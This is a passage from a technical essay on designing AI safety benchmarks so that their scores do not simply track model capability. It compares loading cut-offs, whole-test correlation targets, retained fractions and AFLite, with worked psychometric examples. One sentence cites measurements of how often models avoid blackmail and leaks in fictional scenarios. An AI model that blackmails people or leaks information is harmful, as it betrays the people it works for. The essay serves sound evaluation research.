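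Test makers deal with this by adding a second requirement. Lin and Steedle, in *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, report that large exam programmes check new questions for DIF and also flag those that are too easy, too hard, or do little to separate stronger test-takers from weaker ones. Personality testing has the same pair of checks. Lumen Learning's *Test Construction* presents four criteria that the psychologist Douglas Jackson proposed in 1970. One is that a scale should suppress response style, such as the habit of giving answers that look good. Another is that its items should be consistent with one another, which a test builder can check with item-total correlations.

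Hewitt and Flett (1991), in *Perfectionism in the Self and Social Contexts*, applied both checks with numerical cut-offs. They gave 156 psychology students 122 statements and a questionnaire on social desirability, the tendency to present oneself well. They kept a statement only if it correlated above 0.40 with its own subscale and below 0.25 with the other subscales and with social desirability. They also excluded statements with very high or very low average ratings. This left 45 statements in three subscales of 15.

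Even so, two of the three subscale totals correlated with social desirability, one at −0.25 and the other at −0.39. The −0.39 was for the subscale that measures how much people feel that others expect them to be perfect. Its reliability was 0.87, which implies that its items correlated about −0.23 with social desirability on average. Hewitt and Flett don't specify whether their limit applied to absolute values, but all 15 items could have met an absolute limit of 0.25 and still produced a correlation of −0.39 for the total. With this reliability, 15 items exactly at the limit would have produced a correlation of 0.42.

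This is the accumulation of small loadings described earlier. It happened in a real questionnaire, even though the builders had limited each item's loading and required a minimum signal. Hewitt and Flett thought the correlations were probably genuine, because admitting that one can't meet other people's expectations is undesirable in itself. They may be right. Someone building a safety test could make the same defence if more capable models really are safer, but the limit on each item wouldn't show whether they are.

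Another statistic compares the two loadings directly. It comes from bifactor models, in which one general trait affects every item and each further trait affects only a group of items. Andersson and Luo (2022), in *Impact of Sampling Variability When Estimating the Explained Common Variance*, define the explained common variance of an item as the squared loading on the general trait, divided by the sum of that square and the squared loading on the item's other trait. With safety as the general trait and capability as the other one, this becomes

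item explained common variance = s² / (s² + c²)

It is the share of an item's explained variance that comes from safety. Here is how it works out for three items, next to a plain limit and a limit with a minimum signal:

| Item | c | s | Limit of 0.2 on c | Item explained common variance | Limit of 0.2 on c, and s at least 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.05 | 0.40 | Keep | 0.98 | Keep |
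| Capability-laden | 0.40 | 0.20 | Drop | 0.20 | Drop |
| Noise-dominated | 0.02 | 0.04 | Keep | 0.80 | Drop |

The noise-dominated item gets 0.80 although safety explains less than 0.2% of its variance, because the formula ignores noise. Andersson and Luo mention a suggestion that values above 0.7 to 0.8 are high enough to treat a whole scale as measuring one trait. That threshold would be too lenient here, because a long test of items that all have a value of 0.75 would correlate about 0.5 with capability. To keep the correlation at 0.3, each item would need a value of about 0.91.

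The general trait in a fitted model may also turn out to be capability. A builder who assumed it was safety would then keep exactly the wrong items.

### A limit on the ratio, and the problem of estimating s

Defenders of item limits can answer the problem of accumulation by limiting the ratio of the two loadings. Suppose that, for every item, the absolute value of c is at most r times s. Then in any set of items, the capability loadings can add up to at most r times the sum of the safety loadings. If capability and safety are independent, it follows that

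capability correlation ≤ r / √(1 + r²)

in absolute value. With r = 0.31, it stays below 0.30. This is true of every subscore and short form that anyone could make from the items, and also of weighted scores, provided that no weight is negative. A target for the total can't provide this, because it covers only one sum. Some noise-dominated items would still pass, such as one with c = 0.01 and s = 0.04, so the builder should require a minimum s as well.

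I think this is the best version of the rule, but it needs an estimate of s for every item.

The usual estimate is the item-total correlation. *Properties of the Item Efficiency Index for Minimum Redundancy Item Analysis* recommends subtracting an item's score from its scale's total before correlating the two, since the item would otherwise correlate partly with itself. This correction matters most in short tests, but it doesn't remove capability from the total.

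In the test of 200 items with c = 0.15 and s = 0.10, each item correlates 0.17 with the sum of the others. An item with c = 0.15 and no safety loading would correlate 0.12 with that sum. A builder who read these correlations as safety loadings would give the real safety items a loading of 0.17 instead of 0.10, and would give the pure capability item 0.12, which is more than the real safety items have.

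The builder can do better by first subtracting from the total the part that the capability score predicts. In the same example, the real safety items then correlate 0.08 with the remainder, and the pure capability item correlates 0. But if safer models also tend to be more capable, the subtraction also removes some of the safety trait.

The method also assumes that whatever else the items share is safety. Suppose each item has c = 0.15, s = 0.10 and a loading of 0.30 on some trait related to the multiple-choice format. The items would then correlate 0.31 with the remaining total, so the builder would overestimate their safety loading by a factor of three. A second test of the same safety trait in a different format could expose the error, but Desai and colleagues found that safety tests often correlate more with capability tests than with each other.

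## The case for a target on the whole test

To meet a whole-test target, the builder drops items until the total score's correlation with capability is low enough. This requires only the table of results and the capability scores, so the builder doesn't have to estimate safety loadings.

The main argument for a whole-test target is that people use the total score. Yu and colleagues describe a benchmark as a dataset with a metric that turns the results into a single score, often for a leaderboard. Wang and colleagues describe a developer who chooses a model for an agent by comparing one safety score. According to Ren and colleagues, popular benchmarks also influence where research effort and funding go. Knowing that every item passed a limit of 0.2 is of little use to people who rely on the total if it still correlates 0.78 with capability, as in the earlier test of 200 items.

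A test builder also cannot count on readers to interpret the score carefully. BBQ presents its disambiguated questions as a comparison for the ambiguous ones, but Ren and colleagues report that prominent developers, including Google DeepMind, cite results on the disambiguated questions as safety results. Ren and colleagues conclude that benchmarks should control for capability by design. Desai and colleagues add that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial model releases.

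### Which item to remove

Removing the item with the highest capability loading can raise the total's correlation with capability. To see why, let R be the total's correlation with capability and S its standard deviation. Each item has variance 1, a capability loading c, and a correlation r with the total, which includes the item itself.

The covariance between the total and capability is the sum of the loadings, so R = Σc / S. The total's variance, S², is the sum of the items' covariances with the total, and each of those is r·S. Dividing by S gives S = Σr, and therefore

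R = Σc / Σr

This makes R a weighted average of the items' ratios c/r, with r as the weight. Removing an item with an above-average ratio pulls the average down, and removing one with a below-average ratio pushes it up. To a close approximation, then, removing an item lowers the capability correlation when

c / r > R

The rule is approximate because removing an item also slightly changes the other items' r values. If S′ is the standard deviation of the remaining total, the new correlation is exactly (R·S − c) / S′, which is below R when c > R·(S − S′). In a long test, S − S′ is close to r.

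For example, a test might have 40 items, an average item-total correlation of 0.40 (so S is 16), and a capability correlation of 0.50.

| Item | c | r | c/r | Capability correlation without the item | Loading cut-off of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.503 | Drop |
| B | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.496 | Keep |

The cut-off misclassifies both items for this purpose. In the model with two independent traits, these figures imply a safety loading of about 0.65 for item A and 0.04 for item B. Item A therefore adds some capability to the total but much more safety, while item B adds little of either, mostly capability.

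The ratio misleads when r is negative. An item with c = 0.10 and r = −0.05 has a ratio of −2, although removing it would lower R. Checking whether c is greater than R·r is safer. The difference c − R·r is the item's covariance with the part of capability that the total doesn't predict. If it is positive, more capable models tend to do better on the item than less capable models with the same total. ETS makes much the same comparison between groups of people, and the removal rule has the same limitation. If all items have the same loadings, every ratio equals R, so the rule can't distinguish between items.

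### A method from the 1950s, run in reverse

The ratio comes from work with the opposite aim. In *A Successive Approximation Method of Maximizing Test Validity*, Gleser and DuBois (1951) wanted a total score that correlates as strongly as possible with an outside criterion, such as later success in a course. They called this correlation the test's validity. To decide which items to keep, they divided each item's correlation with the criterion by its item-total correlation and compared the result with the validity of the original test. They then recomputed the ratios against the kept items, calculated a new cut-off, and added or removed items in further cycles.

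Green (1951), in *A Note on Item Selection for Maximum Validity*, discusses methods by Horst and Gulliksen that differ in their mathematics but resemble this one in practice. The calculations were laborious at the time, so Webster (1953), in *Approximating maximum test validity by a non-parametric method*, simplified them to counts of items and of people in the upper half of the scores.

Webster (1956), in *Maximizing test validity by item selection*, then derived the exact condition under which discarding any number of items raises a test's validity. He also discussed why there may be more than one best result. Two test builders who start from the same pool of items may therefore end up with different tests, which is a reason to publish the order in which they removed items along with the final list.

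Someone building a safety test can use the same algebra with capability as the criterion and the inequality reversed, so that they discard items with high ratios instead of the low-ratio items that the original method discards.

### Removing items one at a time

With a computer, a builder can skip the approximation and calculate directly what each removal would do:

1. Choose the target, the capability score and the formula for the total. Set a minimum number of items for each topic.
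2. For every item, calculate the capability correlation of the test without it.
3. Remove the item whose absence brings the correlation closest to the target, unless this would leave a topic with too few items.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the remaining items until the test meets the target or no removal helps.
5. Measure the final correlation on models that played no part in the selection.

The minimum in the first step keeps the procedure from removing, say, every question about chemical weapons. *Item Selection as the Cause and Solution to Validity Problems in Psychology* likewise treats both coverage of the subject and a scale's correlations with other measures as things to protect during selection.

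The builder has to recalculate after every removal because both R and the item-total correlations depend on which items remain. In the earlier test of 100 items, 30 have c = 0.35, 40 have c = 0.10 and 30 have c = −0.35, all with s = 0.3. The test's capability correlation is 0.13, and the three groups have ratios of 0.99, 0.31 and −1.32. A builder who used these starting ratios to remove everything above 0.13 would discard the first two groups.

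| Method | Items left | Capability correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 100 | 0.13 |
| Remove all items with a ratio above 0.13 at once | 30 | −0.72 |
| Remove one item at a time until the correlation is closest to zero | 88 | 0.00 |
| Signed limit of 0.2 on each loading | 70 | −0.28 |
| Absolute limit of 0.2 on each loading | 40 | 0.29 |

The stepwise method stops after 12 removals, when the remaining positive and negative loadings nearly cancel. It keeps more items than either limit and brings the net loading much closer to zero. However, the test still contains many items with strong loadings of both signs, so a builder who wants to publish subscores needs a separate target for each.

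The last step of the procedure guards against improvements that are due to chance. Suppose 200 items all have c = 0.15 and s = 0.10, and a builder measures their loadings on a panel of 50 models. The measured loadings will differ by chance, with a standard error of about 0.14. If the builder removes the 100 items with the highest measured loadings, the capability correlation on that panel falls from about 0.78 to about 0.27. On new models it would be about 0.73, because almost all of the apparent improvement comes from chance differences in the measured loadings.

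Myers (1964), in *Item Analysis and Test Reliability*, included a check of this kind when he compared four indices for selecting items. They included the ratio that Gleser and DuBois had used and a form of item-total correlation. Myers applied the indices to a 32-item multiple-choice test, with an essay test as the criterion. He analysed the items on a sample of 300 people and tried out the selections on three further samples of 100. All four indices worked about equally well.

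This is modest evidence that the ratio has no great advantage in its original use, but the finding probably doesn't carry over to the reverse use. If a multiple-choice test and an essay draw on the same skill, items that correlate with the total score will also tend to predict the essay mark, so a test builder can choose good items without looking at the essay marks. Someone who wants to lower a test's correlation with capability needs the capability loadings, because an item's correlation with the total score doesn't show whether the item measures capability or safety.

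### Raju's two indices of bias

Research on exam bias offers a closer precedent for judging items by their effect on the total. Van der Linden, Raju and Fleer (1995), in *IRT-based internal measures of differential functioning of items and tests*, proposed one index that treats each item on its own and another whose item values add up to the bias of the whole test. Oshima and Morris explain both indices in *An NCME Instructional Module on Raju's Differential Functioning of Items and Tests*.

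Take people from two groups who have the same skill, and let d be the difference between the groups in the chance of passing an item. Let D be the sum of d over all items, which is the difference in expected total scores. Both can vary with skill, so the indices average over the skill levels found in one of the groups, usually the minority:

noncompensatory index of an item = average of d²

compensatory index of an item = average of d·D

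bias of the whole test = average of D² = sum of the compensatory indices

Suppose a test has three biased items. At every skill level, the first two favour one group by 10 percentage points and the third favours the other group by the same amount. Then D is 0.10 and the bias of the whole test is 0.01.

| Item | d | Noncompensatory index | Compensatory index | Bias of the whole test without the item |
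|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 2 | +0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.10 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.04 |

Raju once recommended a cut-off of 0.006 for the noncompensatory index of pass-fail items, which is equivalent to a constant gap of about 8 percentage points. This cut-off would flag all three items. But removing either of the first two is enough to make the test fair overall, while removing only the third would quadruple the test's bias. In the original procedure, the test maker removes items with large compensatory indices one by one until the bias of the whole test is no longer statistically significant.

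Oshima and Morris see this as a practical advantage, because it is hard to write items that are completely free of gender or ethnic differences. Writing safety items that capability doesn't affect is probably at least as hard.

Someone building a safety test can borrow the reasoning more easily than the method. Raju's indices need a fitted model of how skill affects each item. Oshima and Morris list three such models for pass-fail items, and recommend more than 200 people per group for the simplest and more than 1,000 for the most complex. Panels of AI models are much smaller. The stopping rule doesn't suit a small panel either, because with 50 models even a correlation of 0.27 is not significant at the 5% level. A builder who stopped once the correlation was no longer significant would get an easier target by testing fewer models. The builder therefore has to choose a target number for reasons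 other than statistical significance.

### What the target should be

Ren and colleagues count a capability correlation below 40% as low. For comparison, they cite a correlation of 81.5% between the mathematics scores of the SAT and ACT, two US college admission tests meant to measure similar things. In their chat-model data, capability benchmarks correlated 67.5% with each other on average, with a standard deviation of 14.3 points. The 40% threshold is nearly two standard deviations below that average.

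The second comparison is slightly uneven, because a safety test's capability correlation is with a combined score rather than with another single benchmark. The combined score explained 70.8% of the variance in the capability benchmarks, so a typical capability benchmark must have a correlation of about √0.708, or 0.84, with it. TruthfulQA's correlation, at 0.81, is almost as high.

A target correlation of 0.40 weakens the incentive for safetywashing but doesn't remove it. If one model is a standard deviation more capable than another and scores are normally distributed, the more capable model gets the better safety score about 83% of the time at a correlation of 0.80, 62% at 0.40, and 50% at zero.

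The harder problem is that safety itself may rise with capability. If the two traits correlate 0.5, the score on a long test of safety alone can't have a correlation with capability as low as 0.40 unless the builder makes the score noisier or adds items on which capability directly lowers the score. Making the score noisier is easy, because a shorter test is less reliable. With s = 0.4 for every item, cutting the test to nine items is enough to reach 0.40.

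Adding offsetting items keeps the test reliable but pulls its total away from the safety trait. If ρ is the correlation between the traits and the target t is no higher than ρ, the highest correlation that any total can have with safety is

ρ·t + √((1 − ρ²)(1 − t²))

| Correlation between safety and capability | Target 0.40 | Target 0.20 | Target 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
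| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 0.8 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

When the safety trait and capability correlate at 0.5, a target of 0.40 hardly weakens the test, but a target of zero weakens it a lot. If the safety trait follows capability closely, even a target of 0.40 weakens the test a lot. No one can observe the safety trait directly, so no one knows how strongly it correlates with capability. This uncertainty is a good reason to prefer a moderate target to zero.

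Sometimes it may be better not to lower a test's correlation with capability. Ren and colleagues argue that if a test captures a real safety property and still follows capability closely, the property will probably improve as models become more capable, and safety researchers might do more good working on something else. On this view, the high correlation is a useful finding, and trimming the test to bring the correlation down to 0.40 would hide it.

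With a relative standard, a builder doesn't have to choose a single number for every trait. Desai and colleagues take a benchmark's average absolute correlation with tests of some other concept and subtract its average absolute correlation with tests of its own. A positive result means that the benchmark correlates more strongly with tests of the other concept. BBQ accuracy, a measure of bias, scored 0.15 when the other concept was reasoning. OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, scored between −0.62 and −0.52 against three capability concepts, so it belongs with the other over-refusal tests. A builder could require a negative value against every capability concept. This only works if the other tests of the same trait are sound, and a shared question format can distort the comparison.

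The builder of a safety test adapted from a capability test can also compare how strongly each one correlates with general capability. AdvGLUE tests robustness by adding typos and misleading rewordings to standard language tasks. Ren and colleagues found a capability correlation of 65.5% for AdvGLUE and 61.7% for the original tasks, so the changes did not separate robustness from capability.

The target has to specify the capability score as well as a number. On R-Judge, Wang and colleagues found that balanced accuracy correlated 0.71 with MMLU but 0.49 with GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Under a target of 0.50, the test would fail if capability were measured by MMLU and pass if it were measured by GPQA. The builder should also state whether the target applies to the absolute value of the correlation. The biology part of WMDP has a correlation of −0.875, so it would meet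 a signed target of 0.40 even though it is closely tied to capability.

The target needs rechecking as new models appear. Wang and colleagues also measured how often models avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. The correlation between this rate and capability was −0.44 across 21 models and −0.16 across 40, although the difference could be due to chance.

### Why the rule keeps items that measure nothing

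The main flaw of the whole-test target comes from reversing the old method. An item that models pass or fail at random has a ratio of zero. Gleser and DuBois would have discarded it early because it did not help predict their criterion. A builder who wants a low correlation always keeps it, because it adds variance to the total that is unrelated to capability.

Suppose a pool contains 60 real items with c = 0.25 and s = 0.35, and 40 items that are pure noise. The builder removes items one at a time until the capability correlation is 0.40.

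| | Real items | Noise items | Correlation with capability | Correlation with safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60 | 40 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| After | 16 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.56 |

The procedure removes 44 real items and none of the noise. The test meets its target, but its correlation with safety has fallen by the same 27% as its correlation with capability. (A loading cut-off of 0.20 would do even worse here, because it would remove all 60 real items.)

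As with a loading cut-off, the builder can prevent this by first requiring a minimum item-total correlation. In this pool, the noise items have an item-total correlation of 0.04 and the real ones 0.43, so even a low minimum separates them. Together, the 60 remaining real items have a correlation of 0.56 with capability. Since they all have the same loadings, removing some lowers that correlation only by making the test noisier. The builder would have to cut the test to three items to get below 0.40. A pool like this needs new items that measure safety better.

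## The case for keeping a fixed share of the items

A builder who uses a loading cut-off or a whole-test target learns the test's length only after selecting the items. In the pool of 60 identical items, a target of 0.40 would have left three items. With a retained fraction, the builder chooses the length first, ranks the items by capability loading and keeps, say, the lowest half. The ranking should use absolute values, because signed values would favour items on which capable models do badly, as in the earlier test whose capability correlation went from 0 to −0.78.

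Keeping the same share of equally large item pools gives successive editions of a test the same length, which makes the margin of error predictable. A limit of 0.2 might instead leave 200 items in this year's edition and 90 in next year's. For a model that passes about half the items, the standard error of the pass rate would then rise from 3.5 to 5.3 percentage points. A difference between two models that was clear in the first edition might be too small to distinguish from noise in the second.

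The builder also knows in advance what it will cost to test each new model. This matters little for simple tests. Spagliardi and colleagues, for example, paid about $100 to run 29 models on the 12,708 questions of two multiple-choice benchmarks. Knowing the cost matters more when people grade the answers or when each item is a long task for an agent. The builder saves money only on later models, because calculating the loadings requires the panel's results on the full pool.

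### Why ranks may be steadier than sizes

An item's loading depends on the panel. If a builder adds some very weak and some very strong models, capability explains more of the variation in every item, so all the loadings grow. In the simple model with two independent traits, multiplying the standard deviation of capability by v changes a loading from c to

new loading = v·c / √(1 − c² + v²c²)

if nothing else changes. A larger c always gives a larger new loading, so the items stay in the same order.

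| Item | Original panel | Capability twice as spread out | Capability half as spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.13 |
| D | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Items that pass a limit of 0.2 | A and B | A | All four |
| Lowest half | A and B | A and B | A and B |

This is the best argument for using ranks, but real panels also change in ways that can reorder the items. If nearly all the newer models pass an item, its loading shrinks, while the loading of a harder item may grow. Developers may also train their models on one kind of request and not another.

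*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* checks how much item correlations depend on the choice of models, using 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The researchers first used 72 models to calculate each item's correlation with the sum of the other items, which on a capability test is close to a capability loading. They then repeated the calculation on 1,000 random samples of 72 models from a larger group of 122. The new values correlated 0.97 on average with the original ones. When they left out one developer's models at a time, the values correlated 0.997 on average with those from all 122 models.

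These figures suggest that the items keep roughly the same order, but they don't show whether the loadings stay the same size, because a correlation ignores any rise or fall that all items share. The 122 models also included the original 72, so the panels overlapped heavily. Safety items may also be less stable than exam questions.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested how well item estimates carry over between panels that don't overlap. Their estimates are of discrimination, which is how sharply an item separates models that are high on a trait from models that are low on it. They extend the earlier formula for the chance of passing with a discrimination a for each item:

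chance of passing = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

As before, θ is the model's level on the trait and b is the item's difficulty. If a is 1, the chance of passing rises from 38% to 62% as θ goes from half a unit below b to half a unit above it. If a is 3, the same increase in θ raises the chance from 18% to 82%.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues divided their models into two random halves and fitted the formula to each half separately. They picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half and checked the same items' discrimination in the other. On AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, these items kept only 28% of their fitted discrimination, averaged over ten splits. On HarmBench they kept 38%.

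The losses were so large because an item can separate a small group of models perfectly by luck, and its fitted discrimination then grows without limit. The researchers therefore regularised the fit, building in an expectation of ordinary values so that extreme estimates needed more evidence. The top items then kept 68% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench.

Capability loadings are bounded, but extreme measured loadings are also partly due to chance. Suppose the true loadings in a pool have a standard deviation of 0.10, and a builder measures them on 50 models, with a standard error of 0.14. Only about a third of an item's measured distance from the average is then real. The builder can correct for this by moving every loading two thirds of the way towards the average. This may change which items pass a limit of 0.2, but it doesn't change their order, so keeping a fixed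 share of the items gives the same test with or without the correction.

The order of the items is still noisy. With the same figures, two separate panels of 50 models would agree on only about 61% of the items in the lowest half, when chance would give 50%. Two panels of 192 models, the number that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested, would agree on about 73%. Using ranks protects a builder from changes that affect all items alike, but a small panel can still put the wrong items in the lowest half.

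### AFLite

The closest method in machine learning is AFLite, short for "lightweight adversarial filtering". *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) used it to build a test of common sense in which a model decides which of two people or things a blank in a sentence refers to. Paid contributors wrote the sentences, and some contained cues that gave the answer away. In one, a monkey loved playing with balls but ignored blocks because the monkey found "them" exciting. A model can choose the balls only because "loved" and "exciting" are both positive words.

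Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, describe the general method:

1. Train a neural network on a small part of the data and set that part aside. Use the network to turn each remaining item into a list of numbers.
2. Split these items at random into two parts. Train a simple classifier on one part to predict the right answers from the numbers, and try it on the other part. Repeat this with new splits, 64 times for most datasets.
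3. Give each item a predictability score, which is the share of correct predictions among the classifiers that had not trained on it.
4. Remove a slice of the items with the highest scores, such as 500 or 10,000.
5. Score the remaining items again and remove another slice. Stop when the dataset has shrunk to a target size, or when too few items score above a threshold to fill a slice.

The method has two stopping rules, a threshold that works like a loading cut-off and a target size that works like a retained fraction. Le Bras and colleagues note that the two depend on each other, because the threshold determines how many items stay.

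| Dataset | Network behind the scores | What ended the filtering | Items kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | RoBERTa | Threshold of 0.75 | 12,282 of about 47,000 (26%) |
| SNLI | RoBERTa | Target size | 182,000 of 550,000 (33%) |
| SNLI | ESIM with GloVe | Threshold of 0.75 | 138,000 of 550,000 (25%) |
| SNLI | BERT | Threshold of 0.75 | 109,000 of 550,000 (20%) |
| SNLI | RoBERTa | Threshold of 0.75 | 92,000 of 550,000 (17%) |
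| ImageNet | EfficientNet-B7 | Target size | 40% |

SNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, and ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. The three SNLI rows with a threshold use the same data and threshold, but the filtered dataset was one and a half times as large with the weakest network as with the strongest. Keeping a fixed share of the items would have made the filtered datasets the same size.

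The smaller size of the filtered dataset accounts for only part of the drop in accuracy. RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, reached 92.6% accuracy on the full SNLI dataset, 88.3% when trained on a random 92,000 items, and 62.6% on the 92,000 that AFLite kept. Human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the method may remove items that are simply easy.

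Repeated scoring also mattered. When the researchers used a single classifier and removed all the surplus items at once, RoBERTa still reached 72.1%. AFLite needs the repetition because its classifiers learn from whatever items are left. Ranking items by capability loading takes only one pass, as does applying a loading cut-off.

The more important difference is that AFLite is meant to remove items with superficial cues that even a simple classifier can exploit. Weak models may pass many of those items, so removing them could make a test better at separating strong models from weak ones. WinoGrande, which was filtered with AFLite, is one of the twelve benchmarks that Ren and colleagues combined into their capability score.

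Ren and colleagues also examined two robustness tests built from items that existing models got wrong. ANLI pairs passages from Wikipedia and news sources with statements that people wrote to fool the language models of the time, and its capability correlation was 81.5%. ImageNet-A consists of unaltered photographs that vision models find hard to classify, and its correlation with ordinary ImageNet accuracy was 97.9%. They think both tests may have measured something distinct from general capability in earlier models.

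Neither test comes from AFLite, and the figures don't show whether the filtering raised or lowered the correlations. But they show that a test that one generation of models fails can still rank later models almost entirely by capability. A test builder who wants a low correlation with capability has to rank the items directly by their capability loading.

### Short tests that reproduce the full score

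Researchers who build short safety tests keep a much smaller share of the items than AFLite does. For their three 25-item tests, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for items with high information. An item's information is a²·P·(1 − P), where a is the item's discrimination and P is the model's chance of passing. When a model's level matches the item's difficulty, P is 0.5, and an item with a = 3 provides as much information as nine items with a = 1.

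They chose the items using three quarters of the models, then estimated the full scores of the remaining quarter, and repeated this over 20 random splits. For comparison, they drew 100 random sets with the same number of items. The errors below are root-mean-square errors.

| Trait | Error, chosen items | Error, random items | Rank correlation with full score, chosen items | Rank correlation with full score, random items |
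|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Careful item selection reduced the error by about a quarter for refusal strictness but hardly at all for contextual harm. For a combined score from all eight benchmarks, a fixed set of chosen items did better than random items when the sets had 10 to 50 items, but worse when they had more than 50.

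Spagliardi and colleagues suggest why selection saves more on some benchmarks than others. They divided the standard deviation of the items' discrimination by its mean for six safety benchmarks. The ratio ranged from 0.46 for SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 plainly harmful requests, to 0.97 for the biology part of WMDP. When the ratio is high, a few items separate the models far better than the rest, and a selection method can take those first.

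On AIR-Bench 2024, for example, which has 5,694 prompts, six adaptively chosen items gave a ranking that correlated 0.91 with the full one, compared with 0.73 for six random items. By about 50 items, random selection did as well, because adaptive selection had used up the most discriminating items and the random sets had begun to include some of them. The explanation doesn't fit every benchmark. Chosen items had a clear advantage on SimpleSafetyTests despite its low figure, but none on HarmBench, which had a higher figure.

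These studies show that a small share of a safety benchmark can reproduce the full score, but because the researchers chose items for that purpose, they don't show that a small share can be less correlated with capability. A short test that closely tracks the full test should have a similar correlation with capability. TruthfulQA's full score, for example, correlates 0.81 with capability. If a short score correlates 0.94 with that full score and its errors are unrelated to capability, it should correlate about 0.76 with capability. Even if the errors are related to capability, the correlation can't be below 0.56.

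A short test may also not stay informative for future models, according to Fonseca Rivera and colleagues. Spagliardi and colleagues likewise warn that their item estimates describe the models they tested rather than the items in general. They still recommend a fixed set of items over an adaptive one when people need comparable results and a simple procedure. Keeping a fixed share of the items has the same practical appeal.

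### Choosing the share

A drawback of keeping a fixed share is that the share alone doesn't determine the test's capability correlation or reliability. If half the items are kept, how strongly capability affects scores on them may vary widely from pool to pool. However, a builder can calculate both figures at several shares before choosing one.

Suppose a pool has 200 items, all with s = 0.3, and capability loadings spread evenly from 0 to 0.4. The table compares the items with the lowest capability loadings with an average random selection of the same number of items.

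| Share kept | Items | Capability correlation, lowest loadings | Reliability, lowest loadings | Capability correlation, random items | Reliability, random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 200 | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.97 |
| 75% | 150 | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| 50% | 100 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| 25% | 50 | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| 10% | 20 | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.75 |

Keeping half the items would be a reasonable choice in this pool, because it lowers the capability correlation from 0.55 to 0.30 and still leaves reliability at 0.92. But if all 200 items had c = 0.2, keeping any half would give roughly the same figures as keeping random items. The rule helps only to the extent that the loadings differ.

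The random selections are also a useful control because they show how much of the fall comes from shortening the test alone. When 25% of the items are kept, shortening accounts for a fall from 0.55 to 0.52, and the choice of items accounts for the rest.

Studies of short tests already report results at several shares of the items. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared selection methods at six shares, from 2% to 50%, on 70 benchmarks. On the 44 text benchmarks, a model's score on randomly chosen items differed from its full-benchmark score by an average of 7.4 percentage points at a share of 2%, 3.2 points at 10% and 1.1 points at 50%. Only one of five earlier methods designed to select items had a smaller average error than random selection across the six shares.

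Individual random sets can still be far off. As Ling and colleagues explain, models tend to fail the same items, so a set that happens to be too easy raises all their scores, and adding more models to the panel doesn't average this out. A builder who uses random sets as a control should therefore draw many of them.

A builder who keeps 50% of the items because that share brings the correlation with capability down to 0.30 has in effect set a whole-test target, though with a simpler order of removal. As with any such target, the builder should check the final correlation on new models. The fixed share differs from a whole-test target again in the next edition if the builder keeps the same share and reports whatever correlation results. Readers then get tests of equal length and can see whether the link to capability is growing.

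The share should also apply only to items that measure something. In the earlier pool of 60 real items and 40 noise items, the noise items have the lowest loadings, so a builder who kept the half with the lowest loadings would keep all 40 noise items and only 10 real ones. If the builder first removed the noise items by requiring a minimum item-total correlation, keeping half of the rest would leave 30 real items.

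## Whether a low correlation means less capability or more noise

A test's correlation with capability can fall because the score depends less on capability or because it contains more noise. Noise weakens a score's correlation with everything, so if noise caused the drop, the test has also become worse at measuring safety.

### How noise lowers a correlation

The total score is the sum of what the items have in common and the remainders. If the remainders have nothing to do with capability, they add nothing to the covariance between the total and capability, but they do add to the total's standard deviation, by which one divides to get the correlation. The common part's standard deviation is √reliability times that of the total, so

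capability correlation = noise-corrected correlation × √reliability

*A standard for test reliability in group research* gives a general formula that also multiplies by the square root of the other measure's reliability, which here is the reliability of the capability score. Treating that score as exact makes little difference, because Wang and colleagues estimated reliabilities of 0.96 for MMLU and 0.97 for GPQA, and √0.96 is 0.98.

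In a test of ten items with c = s = 0.30, the loadings on each trait add up to 3, so the two traits contribute 3² + 3² = 18 to the variance of the total score. The remainders add 10 × 0.82 = 8.2, which brings the variance to 26.2. The total's correlation with capability is therefore 3 / √26.2, or 0.59. Adding thirty items that are pure noise raises the total's variance by 30.

| | Ten items | Ten items plus thirty noise items |
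|---|---|---|
| Correlation with capability | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| Correlation with the safety trait | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| Reliability | 0.69 | 0.32 |
| Noise-corrected correlation with capability | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The longer test has reached a "low" correlation of 0.40 without measuring safety any better. The noise-corrected correlation stays at 0.71 because it depends only on what the items have in common. For items with equal loadings, it equals the limit c / √(c² + s²) for a very long test.

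This is the first point on which the three rules differ. The thirty extra items are enough to meet a whole-test target of 0.40. They would also push all ten real items out of the lowest half, but a loading cut-off gives the same result for the real items whether or not the extra items are included.

The textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* points out that increasing the number of observations doesn't remove the effect of errors on a correlation, so adding models to the panel would only give a more precise estimate of the longer test's correlation of 0.40.

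### Correcting for noise, and how the correction fails

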